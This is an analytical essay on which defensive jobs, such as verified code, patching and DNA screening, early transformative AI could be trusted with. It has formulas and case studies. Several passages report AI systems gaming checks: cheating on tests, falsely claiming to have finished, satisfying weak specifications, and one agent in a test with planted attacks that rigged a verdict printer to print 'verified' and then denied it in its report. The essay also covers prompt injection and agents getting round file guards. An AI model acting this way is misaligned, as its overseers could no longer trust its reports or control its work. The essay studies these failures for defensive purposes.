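# Which defensive jobs early transformative AI could be trusted with first

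## The jobs, and what it means for one to require more alignment

Early transformative AI means the first AI systems able to change the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, at a time when nobody yet knows how to align much stronger ones. An AI system is aligned to the degree that it reliably tries to do what its principals (the people or organisations it works for) intend, including when nobody is watching. *When is misalignment just a bug* gives a similar definition with two further conditions: the system pursues the intended objective and not merely the metric that stands in for it, and it keeps to the constraints its principals impose.

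Six defensive jobs are candidates for handing to early transformative AI first. Hardening software means removing the flaws that let attackers into programs, either by writing new code with a mathematical proof that it is correct or by repairing old code and testing the repair. Screening DNA orders means checking requests to companies that make synthetic DNA and stopping those that would give a customer the material to make a dangerous pathogen. In vaccine design, an AI proposes molecules that should prepare the immune system for a pathogen, and laboratories and clinical trials then test whether they do.

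An AI that analyses threats reads intelligence, network records or disease reports and tells human decision-makers what is probably happening. An AI that responds to intrusions works inside its owner's network, where it may isolate machines, cancel passwords or shut down services during an attack. An AI that acts against attackers accesses systems its owner does not own, for example to disable the servers an attack comes from.

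The order in which developers hand over these jobs matters because they cannot be sure that a system is aligned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that when harms are severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, nobody can wait for them to happen before choosing a defence. Developers therefore have to choose the first jobs while they still have little evidence about alignment. A job that an unreliable system can do safely provides protection straight away, and some of that protection makes later jobs safer, since a network with fewer flaws gives a system misbehaving inside it fewer openings. Starting with a job that needs more alignment than the system has could cause the damage that the work is meant to prevent.

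### Wrong aims, honest error and hijack

An AI can produce harmful output in three ways. It may have wrong aims and do the harm knowingly. It may have good aims and make a mistake. Or an outsider may hijack it, taking over its behaviour through the material it reads, for instance with instructions hidden in a log file. The usual form of hijack is called prompt injection, which researchers at the AI developer Anthropic describe as following an instruction "smuggled into the data or tool output" that a model processes.

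Shah and colleagues draw similar lines. They call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system does not know that harm will follow. Their example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They call it misuse when a user orders the harm. Hijack resembles misuse because a hostile human is behind it, but a hijacker need not be a user. He may have no account, and his only contact with the system may be a file that it later opens.

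The distinction matters because a remedy for one source of harm may do little about another. Where there is no adversary, Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. A tester who tries a thousand inputs has a fair chance of finding an accidental flaw, because accidental flaws aren't placed to avoid those inputs. A deliberate flaw is placed to pass the check, so it will tend to be where the tester does not look. A hijacker can also have such a flaw placed, and may have studied the defender's tests. Improving a system's aims does nothing to prevent its honest errors and only partly protects against hijacking, because a system that readily follows instructions may follow a stranger's.

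### A property of the job with its checks and permissions

A job's required alignment is how unlikely harmful output must be, given the checks on that job, before it is acceptable to delegate the job to an AI. A check is anything the AI's output must pass before it is used, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a clinical trial or a human reviewer. The standard covers all three sources of harm: bad aims, carelessness and hijacking. A system with excellent aims can therefore still fall short if it is careless or easy to hijack.

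How much alignment a job requires depends on its checks and permissions as well as the job itself. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports this with a formal analysis of when a principal should delegate to an agent whose beliefs or values differ from the principal's own. A principal willing to hand over any decision at all to an agent with different values needs that agent to be almost perfectly aligned. But when the agent can reach problems that the principal cannot, whether to make a particular delegation depends on its expected value, which can be higher for a misaligned but capable agent than for a perfectly aligned one with little reach. These results concern idealised reasoners and do not set a required level of alignment for any real job, but they imply that whether an agent is aligned enough can only be judged for a specific task.

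A job profile describes how a job rates on six factors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it, and several of them reappear here. The list omits hostile input and hazardous by-products, which both matter a good deal in work that faces adversaries.

- How well people can check the output before use. Tomašev and colleagues name formal code verification and mathematical proof as tasks that one can give to a party one does not trust, and open-ended research as a task that needs a trusted party or expensive oversight. With formal verification, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains, a machine checks the code against a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and people need to review only the specification. No machine can check a threat assessment in that way.
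- The size of the harm and whether anyone can reverse it. Anyone can discard a drafted email, and nobody can recall a sent one. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) contains the same rule in general form: the more a system can change, and the harder the change is to undo, the stronger the grounds for trust must be.
- The access granted. An AI's scope is the set of systems and actions that its principals have authorised it to touch or take. Reading a copy of some source code is a small scope, and holding an administrator's password is a large one. Shah and colleagues borrow a precaution from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, whose access the owner restricts and whose behaviour the owner monitors.
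- The time available for review. A vaccine candidate can wait months for trial results. An intrusion cannot. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, an analyst at the security company Symantec describes an attack of September 2026 on a Dutch institute for vulnerability disclosure, in which AI agents did the work after the break-in. Detection took 19 minutes, but the response began only 19 hours later, and containment took nine hours more. Human review at that pace would leave an automated responder either idle or unsupervised.
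- Exposure to hostile input. Attackers write part of what an intrusion responder reads, since their commands and file names end up in its logs. An AI that works from a specification its principals wrote may never read a word from an attacker.
- Hazardous by-products, meaning knowledge or tools produced in protective work that would help an attacker. Even a good patch can be one. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google reported in November 2026 that it had found an AI system which compared website software before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, and attacked sites still running the old version.

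### The arithmetic of a check

A short formula shows how a check can stand in for alignment:

expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × H

N is the number of outputs, p the probability that a given output is harmful, c the probability that the check catches a harmful output, and H the loss from each harmful output that gets through. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, each harmful output that gets through does 100 units of harm, and the principals tolerate 1 unit of expected harm in total. Then N × H is one million, so p × (1 − c), the chance that an output is harmful and gets through, can be at most one in a million.

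| Probability that the check catches a harmful output (c) | Highest permitted p | Harmful outputs per run, on average | Harmful outputs that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| no check | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The principals are equally safe in every row. With the best check, they can accept an AI that produces ten harmful outputs per run, while with no check they need an AI that produces only one per hundred runs. The share of missed faults rises a hundredfold when the share caught drops from 0.999 to 0.9, which looks like a modest decline, and the AI has to be a hundred times more reliable to compensate.

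Most of the job profile fits the formula. Checkability and review time determine c, access and reversibility mainly affect H, and hostile input raises p. Hazardous by-products fit poorly because a correct patch does not count as a harmful output and no check on its correctness will stop it. The patch may still do harm by showing attackers where the flaw was.

### Where the formula misleads

The most dangerous mistake is to measure c on the wrong faults. Suppose the top row's p of 0.001 means that nine outputs in 10,000 contain an honest error and one contains a deliberate fault. If the check catches 99.9 per cent of honest errors but only half of deliberate faults, the loss is 0.9 units from honest errors and 50 from deliberate faults. An evaluator who tested the check only on accidental bugs and applied the result to all faults would report a total loss of 1.

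This can happen without the AI having grand wrong aims. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers catch, so the errors that remain are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is concerned with alignment research, where human judgement is often systematically wrong and nobody can safely wait for the consequences. Its argument has less force for a patch that a test suite can exercise, but it has some, because a system can also learn to satisfy a test suite. According to developers' own figures cited in the paper, on impossible coding tasks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Impossible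 tasks are a special case, so neither number is an estimate of p for ordinary work, but both are a reason to doubt any c that an evaluator obtained from the mistakes of human programmers.

Copies of one model also tend to fail together, which Bowkis and colleagues attribute to shared weights, data and training. In the illustration, with p at 0.001 and independent failures, each run has about ten harmful outputs. If all copies fail together, 999 runs in a thousand are clean and every output in the remaining run is harmful. If the check likewise stops or passes the whole batch, the principals face a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million units, though the formula still gives an expected loss of 1. The reviewer may also be another copy of the model that wrote the output. Whatever caused the fault may then keep the reviewer from noticing it, making c lowest when a fault is present. Multiplying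 an average p by an average (1 − c) would then understate even the expected loss.

Correlation does have one advantage for the defender. A tester learns little about the next output from an honest error, but a fault that someone recognises as deliberate is a reason to stop all the copies. Suppose an AI put a fault into every output, reviewers with a c of 0.9 examined the outputs one at a time before release, and work stopped at the first catch. On average, about 0.11 faults would get through and cause about 11 units of harm, whereas the formula predicts 100,000. But a capable system with wrong aims would probably not do this, because its best chance would be to behave well until it met an output with a low c and a high H.

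For jobs where a failure could be catastrophic, principals need a limit on the worst case as well as on the expected loss. A company can absorb a hundred small failures in a decade and still come out ahead, but after an engineered pandemic there may be no later gains to offset the loss. One precaution that Shah and colleagues list against AI mistakes is to avoid deployment where the stakes are extreme.

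Finally, c depends on N, because reviewers tire and run out of hours. ITPro's *Cybersecurity in the age of Mythos* gives figures for an early trial of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, though the article deserves some caution because it draws on a security vendor's briefing. In about six weeks the model flagged 23,000 candidate software flaws, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, and people managed to verify and triage about 1,900 of those serious ones. If the software's owners had acted on all 6,202 anyway, c would have been only about 0.31, even with reviewers who never missed anything.

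### Verifying the output and verifying the process

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an evaluation output-focused when it concentrates on the work itself and process-focused when it concentrates on whatever produced the work. His example is a string theory textbook by some professors. A physicist could check the equations, while a reader who cannot follow them would have to ask who the professors are and how they wrote the book. Most real evaluation mixes the two. Even a machine-checked proof requires trusting the checker, which is itself a program that somebody wrote.

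In the formula, output-focused verification supplies c, and process-focused verification supplies reasons to believe that p is low. The lower c is against deliberate faults, the more the principals need to know about the AI itself. Carlsmith treats this as a problem of generalisation, in which people observe how a system behaves on work they can check well and try to establish whether it behaves the same way on work they can't. They can also try to examine its internal workings. But an AI that hides its aims could behave well on just the work people can check, so showing that p is small is much harder for deliberate faults than for honest errors.

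Carlsmith is most hopeful about work that people can judge by experiment or formal methods, and least hopeful about work they can judge only by thinking and arguing. He is writing about alignment research, but the distinction applies fairly well to defensive jobs. People can check a proof formally or test a vaccine candidate by experiment, but they may never be able to test a judgement about what a foreign hacking group intends, or may be able to only after somebody has acted on it.

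### Human workers, and the job left undone

No employer asks for proof that a system administrator will do harm less than once in a million tasks, but there are reasons to ask more of an AI. Carlsmith notes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is mostly trying to do good work, and that such evidence may be harder to get for AIs. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* contrasts delegating to a person, who is then accountable, with using an autonomous AI, where the constraints fall on the system and the consequences on the people and organisations around it. An administrator who plants a back door risks prison, while a model faces no comparable penalty. A hundred copies of one model might also all make the same mistake on the same night, which a hundred administrators are unlikely to do.

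Still, human insiders do commit sabotage, and human programmers wrote the flaws that now need patching. A reasonable comparison is between an AI with its checks and a human with theirs, and it also has to account for volume. If an AI's patches are harmful as often as a human programmer's, but it writes a hundred times as many, then a hundred times as many harmful patches will get through the same check. That may be worthwhile if the benefits grow in proportion and the harms stay small and separate, but not if a single failure can bring down everything the AI has touched.

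The other comparison is with not doing the job, which has become riskier in software security. Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, quoted in SC Media's *The agentic SOC*, found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully resolve known vulnerabilities and completely fixed only 26 per cent of those on the US government's list of critical ones. Attackers are much faster. Infosecurity Magazine reports an estimate that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes a campaign against the print-management software PaperCut in which an attacker went from starting to build exploits to breaking into a real victim in under four hours. Investigators eventually counted compromised installations at 395 organisations, though the attacker gained full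 administrative control at only 12 of them. That campaign does not establish that every flaw is exploited so quickly.

Figures like these can help set the tolerated loss, which the illustration fixed at 1 without giving a reason. If leaving the flaws open would cause 50 units more loss than having them patched, the principals could accept an expected loss of up to 50 from delegation and still do no worse, and every permitted p in the table would rise fiftyfold. But ordinary break-ins, however many, do not justify risking irrecoverable harm. The principals also seldom have to choose between full delegation and none, since they can often keep the AI and remove some of its permissions.

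### One patch, two permissions

Suppose two AIs write identical patches for a flaw in a hospital's server software. The first may only propose its patch, which goes into a queue and through a test suite before an engineer decides whether to install it. The second may install its patch on the running servers without asking anyone. The second AI requires more alignment, even though the task is the same, because it can change the servers without an engineer's approval.

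Under the definition, installing patches requires more alignment than proposing them. If the tests and the engineer together catch 90 per cent of harmful patches, including deliberate ones, then on the earlier figures the proposing AI needs a p of 0.00001 or less. The installing AI has no such check, so it needs a p of 0.000001 or less, which is ten times stricter. Permission to install can also raise H, because credentials that let an AI install this patch may also let it install something else or erase the patient records. If its worst output does 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, and the principals use that figure for H, the permitted p falls by another factor of a hundred, to one in a hundred million. In this made-up case, the added access tightens the requirement more than the missing check does.

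Once someone knows that this patch is good, it carries the same risk as any identical patch. But the principals must decide on the permission beforehand, and the permission covers everything the AI might do with it, including patches it has not yet written.

A more serious objection is that "may only propose" can be a formality. An engineer with 300 patches in the queue may approve them without reading them because they passed the tests. The code then runs with all the server's privileges, so a deliberate fault in an unread patch can do much of what an AI with the password could have done. The restriction is only as effective as the engineers' review, so a hospital that wants to rely on it should plant faults in some patches and measure how many its engineers catch.

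There is also a case for letting the AI install patches, because a good patch protects nobody until it is installed. The hospital could let the AI install on a few servers first and automatically restore the old version if something breaks. This limits the damage from accidental errors that show up early, but it does much less against a deliberate fault that lies dormant until every server has the patch. A narrower permission would let the AI take only steps that the hospital has approved in advance, such as closing remote access to a vulnerable server until an engineer has read the patch. Eurasia Review recommends interim restrictions of this kind. The AI could then act within minutes without being able to change the code. Even this permission needs limits, because cutting off the wrong server at the wrong moment can injure patients too.

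## Writing code that carries a machine-checked proof

Engineers who approve patches without reading them are a weak check. If code comes with a proof that a machine can check, people need to read only the specification. The AI that writes the code then needs little alignment to be trusted not to cause harm that the specification rules out, but it needs more where the specification leaves harm open.

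### How an untrusted author can supply trusted code

People first write a specification in a formal language and lock it so that whoever writes the code cannot change it. The AI then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A checker checks that each step of the proof follows. If every step does, the program can go into use. Otherwise, it goes back to the AI.

This works because checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes great ingenuity. A simple checker can therefore verify the work of an AI far more capable than the people who built the checker. A sound checker will reject any program that breaks its specification, whether the AI had wrong aims, made a mistake or followed a hijacker's instructions. A test suite can't give this assurance because it tries only some inputs, while a proof covers all of them.

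Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this idea to packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside the kernel, the core of an operating system. A faulty program there can damage the whole machine. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the kernel's owner publishes a safety policy, an outside author supplies a program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. They point out that the kernel needs neither cryptography nor a trusted third party, so it does not matter who wrote the program. The kernel checked each proof only once, in one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made by the other methods they compared.

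Their policy covered only safety, so a filter could satisfy it and still let the wrong packets through. Today's tools can check a program against a full description of what it should do. Dafny is a programming language with specifications and proofs built in, and Verus adds them to Rust programs. Both pass the routine logic to an automated solver. Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, in which a small kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) checks every step of a proof.

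### A bounds-checked copy

The following made-up example copies the first n bytes of one buffer, a fixed-length block of memory, into another. We assume n is not negative and the buffers do not overlap.

```
copy(src, dst, n) returns ok

Specification
  A. ok is true exactly when n <= length(src) and n <= length(dst)
  B. if ok is true, dst[i] = src[i] for every i from 0 to n - 1
  C. apart from the bytes copied under B, memory stays the same

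Code
  if n > length(src) or n > length(dst): return false
  k = 0
  while k < n:
      dst[k] = src[k]
      k = k + 1
  return true
```

The proof has to show that the program never reads or writes outside a buffer. The program stops before copying if n is greater than either buffer's length, and the copying line runs only while k is less than n, so k is always a valid position in both buffers.

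It also has to show that the result is right. The author does this by supplying an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that the first k bytes of dst match those of src and the rest of memory has not changed. This holds at the start, when k is 0, and each pass preserves it. When the loop ends, k equals n, so the invariant implies clauses B and C. Clause A follows from the opening test.

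If the author leaves out the opening test, the argument about positions fails and the checker rejects the program. A tester who tried only short messages would have missed the error.

### What people and AI systems can prove

Until recently, proofs like this took too much work to be practical for most software. seL4 is an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, and its developers reported in 2009 that verifying it took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. A verified version of Raft, a protocol for keeping several servers in agreement, has about 1,000 lines of implementation and more than 30,000 lines of proof, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives a more typical range of three to ten lines of proof per line of code.

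AI systems have sharply reduced the effort of writing verified code. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) reported that off-the-shelf models produced verified code from a given specification 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. *VeriContest* (May 2026) contains about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust. Given both the code and its specification, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found an acceptable Verus proof on its first attempt for only 13.95 per cent of them.

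By October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had reported proofs for all 1,007 problems in the VeriContest benchmark's files (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). They translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, with a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per theorem. The whole run cost $1,792.

Serbanuta and colleagues work for a verification company and were testing its product. They also allowed up to 40 submissions per theorem, so their result is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's single attempt. But they also gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs under the benchmark's original Verus rules, and it failed on only one. The switch to Lean therefore probably explains little of the improvement.

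Competition problems are short, but real software has many parts that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 projects adapted from real code repositories. The agents had to write the code and prove that it met 2,705 human-reviewed specifications. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. It tended to fail where many proofs depended on a fact about the whole program that it had not found. The agents had 90 minutes per project and ran on models older than Opus 5.5, so these figures may already understate what AI can do.

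### A pipeline that trusts no agent

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, by Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet, describes the fullest attempt so far to produce code without having to trust its author. In his pipeline, AI agents, mostly running Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications.

The agents built checkers for the answers of automated solvers. A SAT solver, for example, determines whether a logical formula can be true. If it can, the solver supplies values that make it true, which anyone can check. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", it has no values to supply, so it has to supply a certificate instead.

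LRAT is a format for such certificates in which each step lists the earlier statements it depends on. For example, these four statements cannot all be true: x or y; x or not y; not x or y; not x or not y. If x were false, y would have to be true by the first statement and false by the second, so x must be true. But then the third and fourth contradict each other in the same way. Because the certificate lists which statements to combine, the checker does not have to search for them, which keeps it simple enough to verify.

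The agents' verified LRAT checker ran about as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single processor thread. On eight threads, it took 38% of the unverified checker's time. Philipp made these measurements on one busy laptop and calls them indicative, but they suggest that a proof of correctness need not make a program slow.

Verus turns a program and its specification into logical queries, and accepts the program if a solver called z3 reports that each query is unsatisfiable. A bug in z3 could make Verus accept a wrong program, and people have found dozens of such bugs. The agents extended z3 to write certificates and built verified checkers for them. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, which removed z3 from the trusted base for those packages. Checking the certificates took about as long as Verus's own verification.

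Seventeen of the packages were examples that Philipp or his agents wrote, and the other three were the checkers themselves. The result therefore does not show how much of other people's Verus code the method would cover.

A trusted base consists of the parts that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to work on computer security in 1981. Philipp's pipeline still had to trust:

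- the core of Isabelle, the compilers, and the front end of Verus, which reads the Rust program and begins translating it into queries
- several parsers, which read the input files, and the code that prints the verdict
- the tools that protect the specifications and enforce the pipeline's rules
- the specifications themselves, which came to about 5,100 lines, including a second version of some of them for Verus, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust.

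Once a human and several reviewing agents had examined a specification, it became read-only for the agents implementing it. In a test with planted attacks, the system blocked changes made through editing tools but not changes made to the same file with an ordinary shell command. Philipp fixed this, but the guards still run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could bypass them by writing to a file from a programming language they do not monitor.

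The planted attacks included five false certificates, and the verified checkers rejected them all. The six gaps that Philipp found were all in the code and procedures around the checkers. One attacking agent had changed the function that prints the verdict so that a secret setting would make it print "verified" for a rejected proof, and it stated in its final report that it had created nothing. A machine-checked proof cannot protect an owner who lets the code's author control how the verdict is printed.

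### Harm that the specification leaves open

If clause A were missing from the copy example, the checker would accept a program that always returned false and copied nothing, because that program would satisfy B and C. Without clause C, the checker could accept a program that copied the message correctly but also overwrote a password stored next to it.

The specification of the LRAT checker in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* has a similar gap. It requires that the checker never accept a bad certificate. A checker could meet that requirement and still reject good certificates on a secret trigger or send a copy of its input to an extra output. Philipp did not build these back doors, but he concludes that only a review of the specification would catch them.

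An AI can exploit such gaps without hostile aims. Tan trained models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but some of the gain came from models that had learned to satisfy weak specifications without solving the problem. In a milder case, Ye and colleagues found five runs in which an agent swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler, less efficient one. The replacements behaved correctly, and the specifications did not cover efficiency. That omission could matter on a public server, because an attacker can overload slow code more easily.

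Specifications also often omit timing. Suppose a specification requires a function to return true exactly when a password is correct. A program that compares the characters one by one and stops at the first mismatch meets that specification. But a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can measure the delay and work out the password letter by letter. Most proofs also don't cover hardware faults, because they assume that the processor and memory behave as modeled.

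Suppose, again with invented figures, that one output in a thousand is harmful and that nine in ten of the harmful outputs break the specification. Even a perfect checker then has a c of only 0.9 in the previous section's formula, which in the earlier table required an AI a hundred times more reliable than this one. An AI that wanted to do harm would choose only harms that the specification allows. The proof has a c of zero against those, so any protection has to come from elsewhere.

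A better specification can provide some protection. It can require the LRAT checker to accept every valid certificate as well as reject every invalid one. It can also include timing as a property to verify, and existing tools look for secret-dependent timing in compiled programs, within limits. People can also restrict what the program may do when it runs, because an extra output is of little use to an attacker if the program can't access the network or files.

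How much harm a hostile author can do also depends on the task. Clauses A to C fix the result of the copy for every input, so a hostile author can exploit little beyond timing and other side effects. A specification for a web browser would leave much more of the program's behavior unspecified.

### Bugs in the checker and in the unverified parts

Checkers have bugs too, and an AI that benefits from passing a check has a reason to look for them. Philipp found that three proof checkers accepted "proofs" of false claims, and he lists three known bugs in the version of Verus he used that each let a false statement pass as proved. More crudely, an AI can add a line of Verus code that makes the verifier assume something without proof, and anything can be proved from a false assumption. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a model in an earlier research project learned to do this.

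In Vero, the grader rejected 14 per cent of the best agent's unproved specifications as cheating. This kind of cheating is fairly easy to catch once people look for it. Serbanuta and colleagues required the theorem to stay byte-for-byte identical to the original, allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecked each accepted proof in a fresh copy of the project. For subtler bugs, Philipp's answer is to use two checkers that rely on different software, so that a false certificate has to get past both.

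Experience with verified software gives some idea of how often things go wrong when its authors are honest. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found none in the verified protocols. Faria (2017) quotes these findings in a mailing-list reply, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, because people sometimes miss them and cite the study as evidence that verification does not work.

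CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has a similar record. By 2011, the Csmith project, which tested C compilers on randomly generated programs, had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. After about six processor-years of testing, it had not found a program that the development version of CompCert compiled wrongly, though earlier versions did have errors in their unverified parts. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that the bugs found since then were in the specification and the unverified parts, mostly in the last stage, which prints the assembly instructions.

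These studies are good evidence that proofs stop honest errors, but weaker evidence about deliberate faults, because none of the authors was trying to plant one. A hostile author would know to plant faults in the unverified parts. The obvious precaution is to have someone else write those parts, or to check them as carefully as any other untrusted code. Philipp's agents wrote the parsers as well as the proofs. When 18 errors were planted in one parser as a test, 15 got past the agents' own tests, and three of those 15 could have led to false verdicts. The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

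### When the AI also writes the specification

Writing specifications is slow, so developers will want AI to do that too. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that "verified" may then mean very little. They rebuilt an existing system in which a model writes code in Dafny before translating it to Python. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the system's programs on one standard set of problems, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish running. The system's prompt did not ask for such statements, so this is a weakness of the score more than of the model.

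Their own system does require a specification, but between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer be zero or more, a program that always returns zero passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. On *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification from a plain description on its first attempt only 48.31 per cent of the time. Newer models may well be better at writing specifications, but that does not mean they will be more honest about them.

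Having another AI review the draft helps somewhat. In Philipp's project, separate agents carried out six reviews of a formal description of part of Verus, and four of the reviews found serious errors while the project's automatic validator reported full success. One reviewer built a false proof that passed the entire pipeline. But nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and a model that deliberately put a loophole in the specification might also leave it out of its review.

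Attempting a proof can also expose a faulty specification. The specification for *BesFS* (2018), a verified file system, at first required the reading position in a file to be less than the file's length. This made the proof impossible to complete, because the only valid position in an empty file is 0, and the file's length is also 0. But a specification that demands too little makes the proof easier, so nobody has a reason to recheck it.

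It helps to test the specification separately. Vempaty and colleagues recommend a method from *VeriContest*, which checks whether the specification rejects known wrong answers. Serbanuta and colleagues could check 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications against test suites of right and wrong answers. For the other 349, they relied mostly on review by an AI agent, and part of that review covered only samples. A person who writes the test answers without seeing the AI's draft has a fair chance of noticing an accidentally omitted clause. To catch deliberate omissions, the principals still need people who understand the specification well enough to have written it. If the AI drafts the specification and no such person reads it, the AI must be nearly as aligned as it would need to be to write code without a proof.

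### How much software has a specification

Very little software has a specification that a machine could check a proof against. Tan writes that verification protects a narrow set of components, such as kernels, compilers, cryptography and access control, while the software around them ships without it. Even basic interfaces may lack a formal description. *The Design and Implementation of a Verified File System* (2020) reports that no formal specification existed for the standard file operations of Unix-like systems, so there was nothing to check the file system's own specification against. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* adds that even existing formal specifications are rarely complete, though Antithesis sells software testing and has an interest in saying so.

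Making proofs easier to produce will not fix this by itself. Somebody still has to decide what a hospital's booking system should do when two doctors change the same appointment, and the people who know may never have written it down. Translating a statement into formal language is slow even when experts agree on what it means. Tan mentions a project in which a team of mathematicians took a month to put the statement of one theorem into Lean.

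But some useful properties can be specified without describing what a program is for. Necula and Lee's kernel applied one safety policy to every filter, and a similar policy could require that a program never read outside its buffers. A proof of that would rule out a large class of security flaws, though the program might still not do what it was meant to do. Developers can get part of this benefit without full proofs by translating old code into Rust. An AI with doubtful alignment could therefore do a good deal of valuable work on general safety properties and on small components with precise specifications, but not yet on most of the world's software.

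### Job profile

The profile below assumes that people write the specification or understand every line of it, that the AI cannot alter the checker or the verdict it prints, and that the finished program runs with no more access than it needs. Under those conditions, the job requires little alignment.

| Factor | Writing code with a machine-checked proof |
|---|---|
| Checking before use | Excellent for properties in the specification. The proof gives no protection on properties outside it. |
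| Size and reversibility of harm | Potentially large, because verified code tends to go into kernels and cryptography. Owners can replace the code but cannot recover leaked secrets. |
| Access | Small. The AI needs a working copy of the source code, and no access to running systems. |
| Time for review | Ample. Machines can recheck proofs quickly, and people can take as long as they need over the specification. |
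| Hostile input | Low if the AI reads only its principals' material, and higher if it also reads outside code or documentation. |
| Hazardous by-products | Few for new code. When the AI tries to verify software already in use, a failed proof can reveal a flaw that attackers could exploit. |

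## Rewriting and patching code that is checked by tests and review

Most software has no specification, so its owners have to check an AI's changes in weaker ways. A compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, rejects code with certain kinds of error. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers, and human reviewers read the changes.

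A compiler's guarantees, like a proof's, hold for all inputs, but they cover only the same few properties for every program, not whether a particular program does what it is meant to do. Tests check that, but only on the inputs someone chose. Reviewers can in principle notice any problem, but they may not. A mistake or back door can therefore get through if it breaks no compiler rule, isn't triggered by the tested inputs and looks reasonable to a reviewer.

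### What safe Rust rules out

C and C++ leave it to the programmer to use memory correctly. The Rust compiler instead tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and which parts may use it at a given moment. Programmers call code safe Rust if it follows these rules without exemptions. Safe Rust rules out:

- reading or writing outside a buffer
- using memory after the program has freed it, or freeing it twice
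- reading memory before the program has put anything in it
- data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordination and at least one of them changes it.

The compiler prevents most of these errors before the program runs. It often can't determine in advance whether a position is inside a buffer, so it adds a check that halts the program if the position is outside. If the earlier copy example were written in safe Rust without the opening test, it would halt before overwriting anything outside the buffer. But the compiler would accept a version that copied one byte too few.

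Safe Rust still allows other errors. A program can give wrong answers, skip a password check, run a command that an attacker typed into a form, or reveal a secret through its timing. It can also run out of memory by failing to free what it no longer needs. Halting is safer than corrupting memory, but an attacker who can make a server halt can take it offline.

Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code as unsafe, which they must do to call a C library, for example. Inside the block, the compiler permits operations that it cannot verify and relies on the author to get them right. A mistake there can corrupt memory that safe code uses. *Miri*, a tool from Rust's developers, can detect such mistakes while a program runs, but only on the inputs somebody runs it with. An owner who does not trust the AI should therefore forbid unsafe blocks or have someone else review each one. The owner also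 has to trust the compiler and the standard library, both of which have had bugs.

### Plans to translate old code

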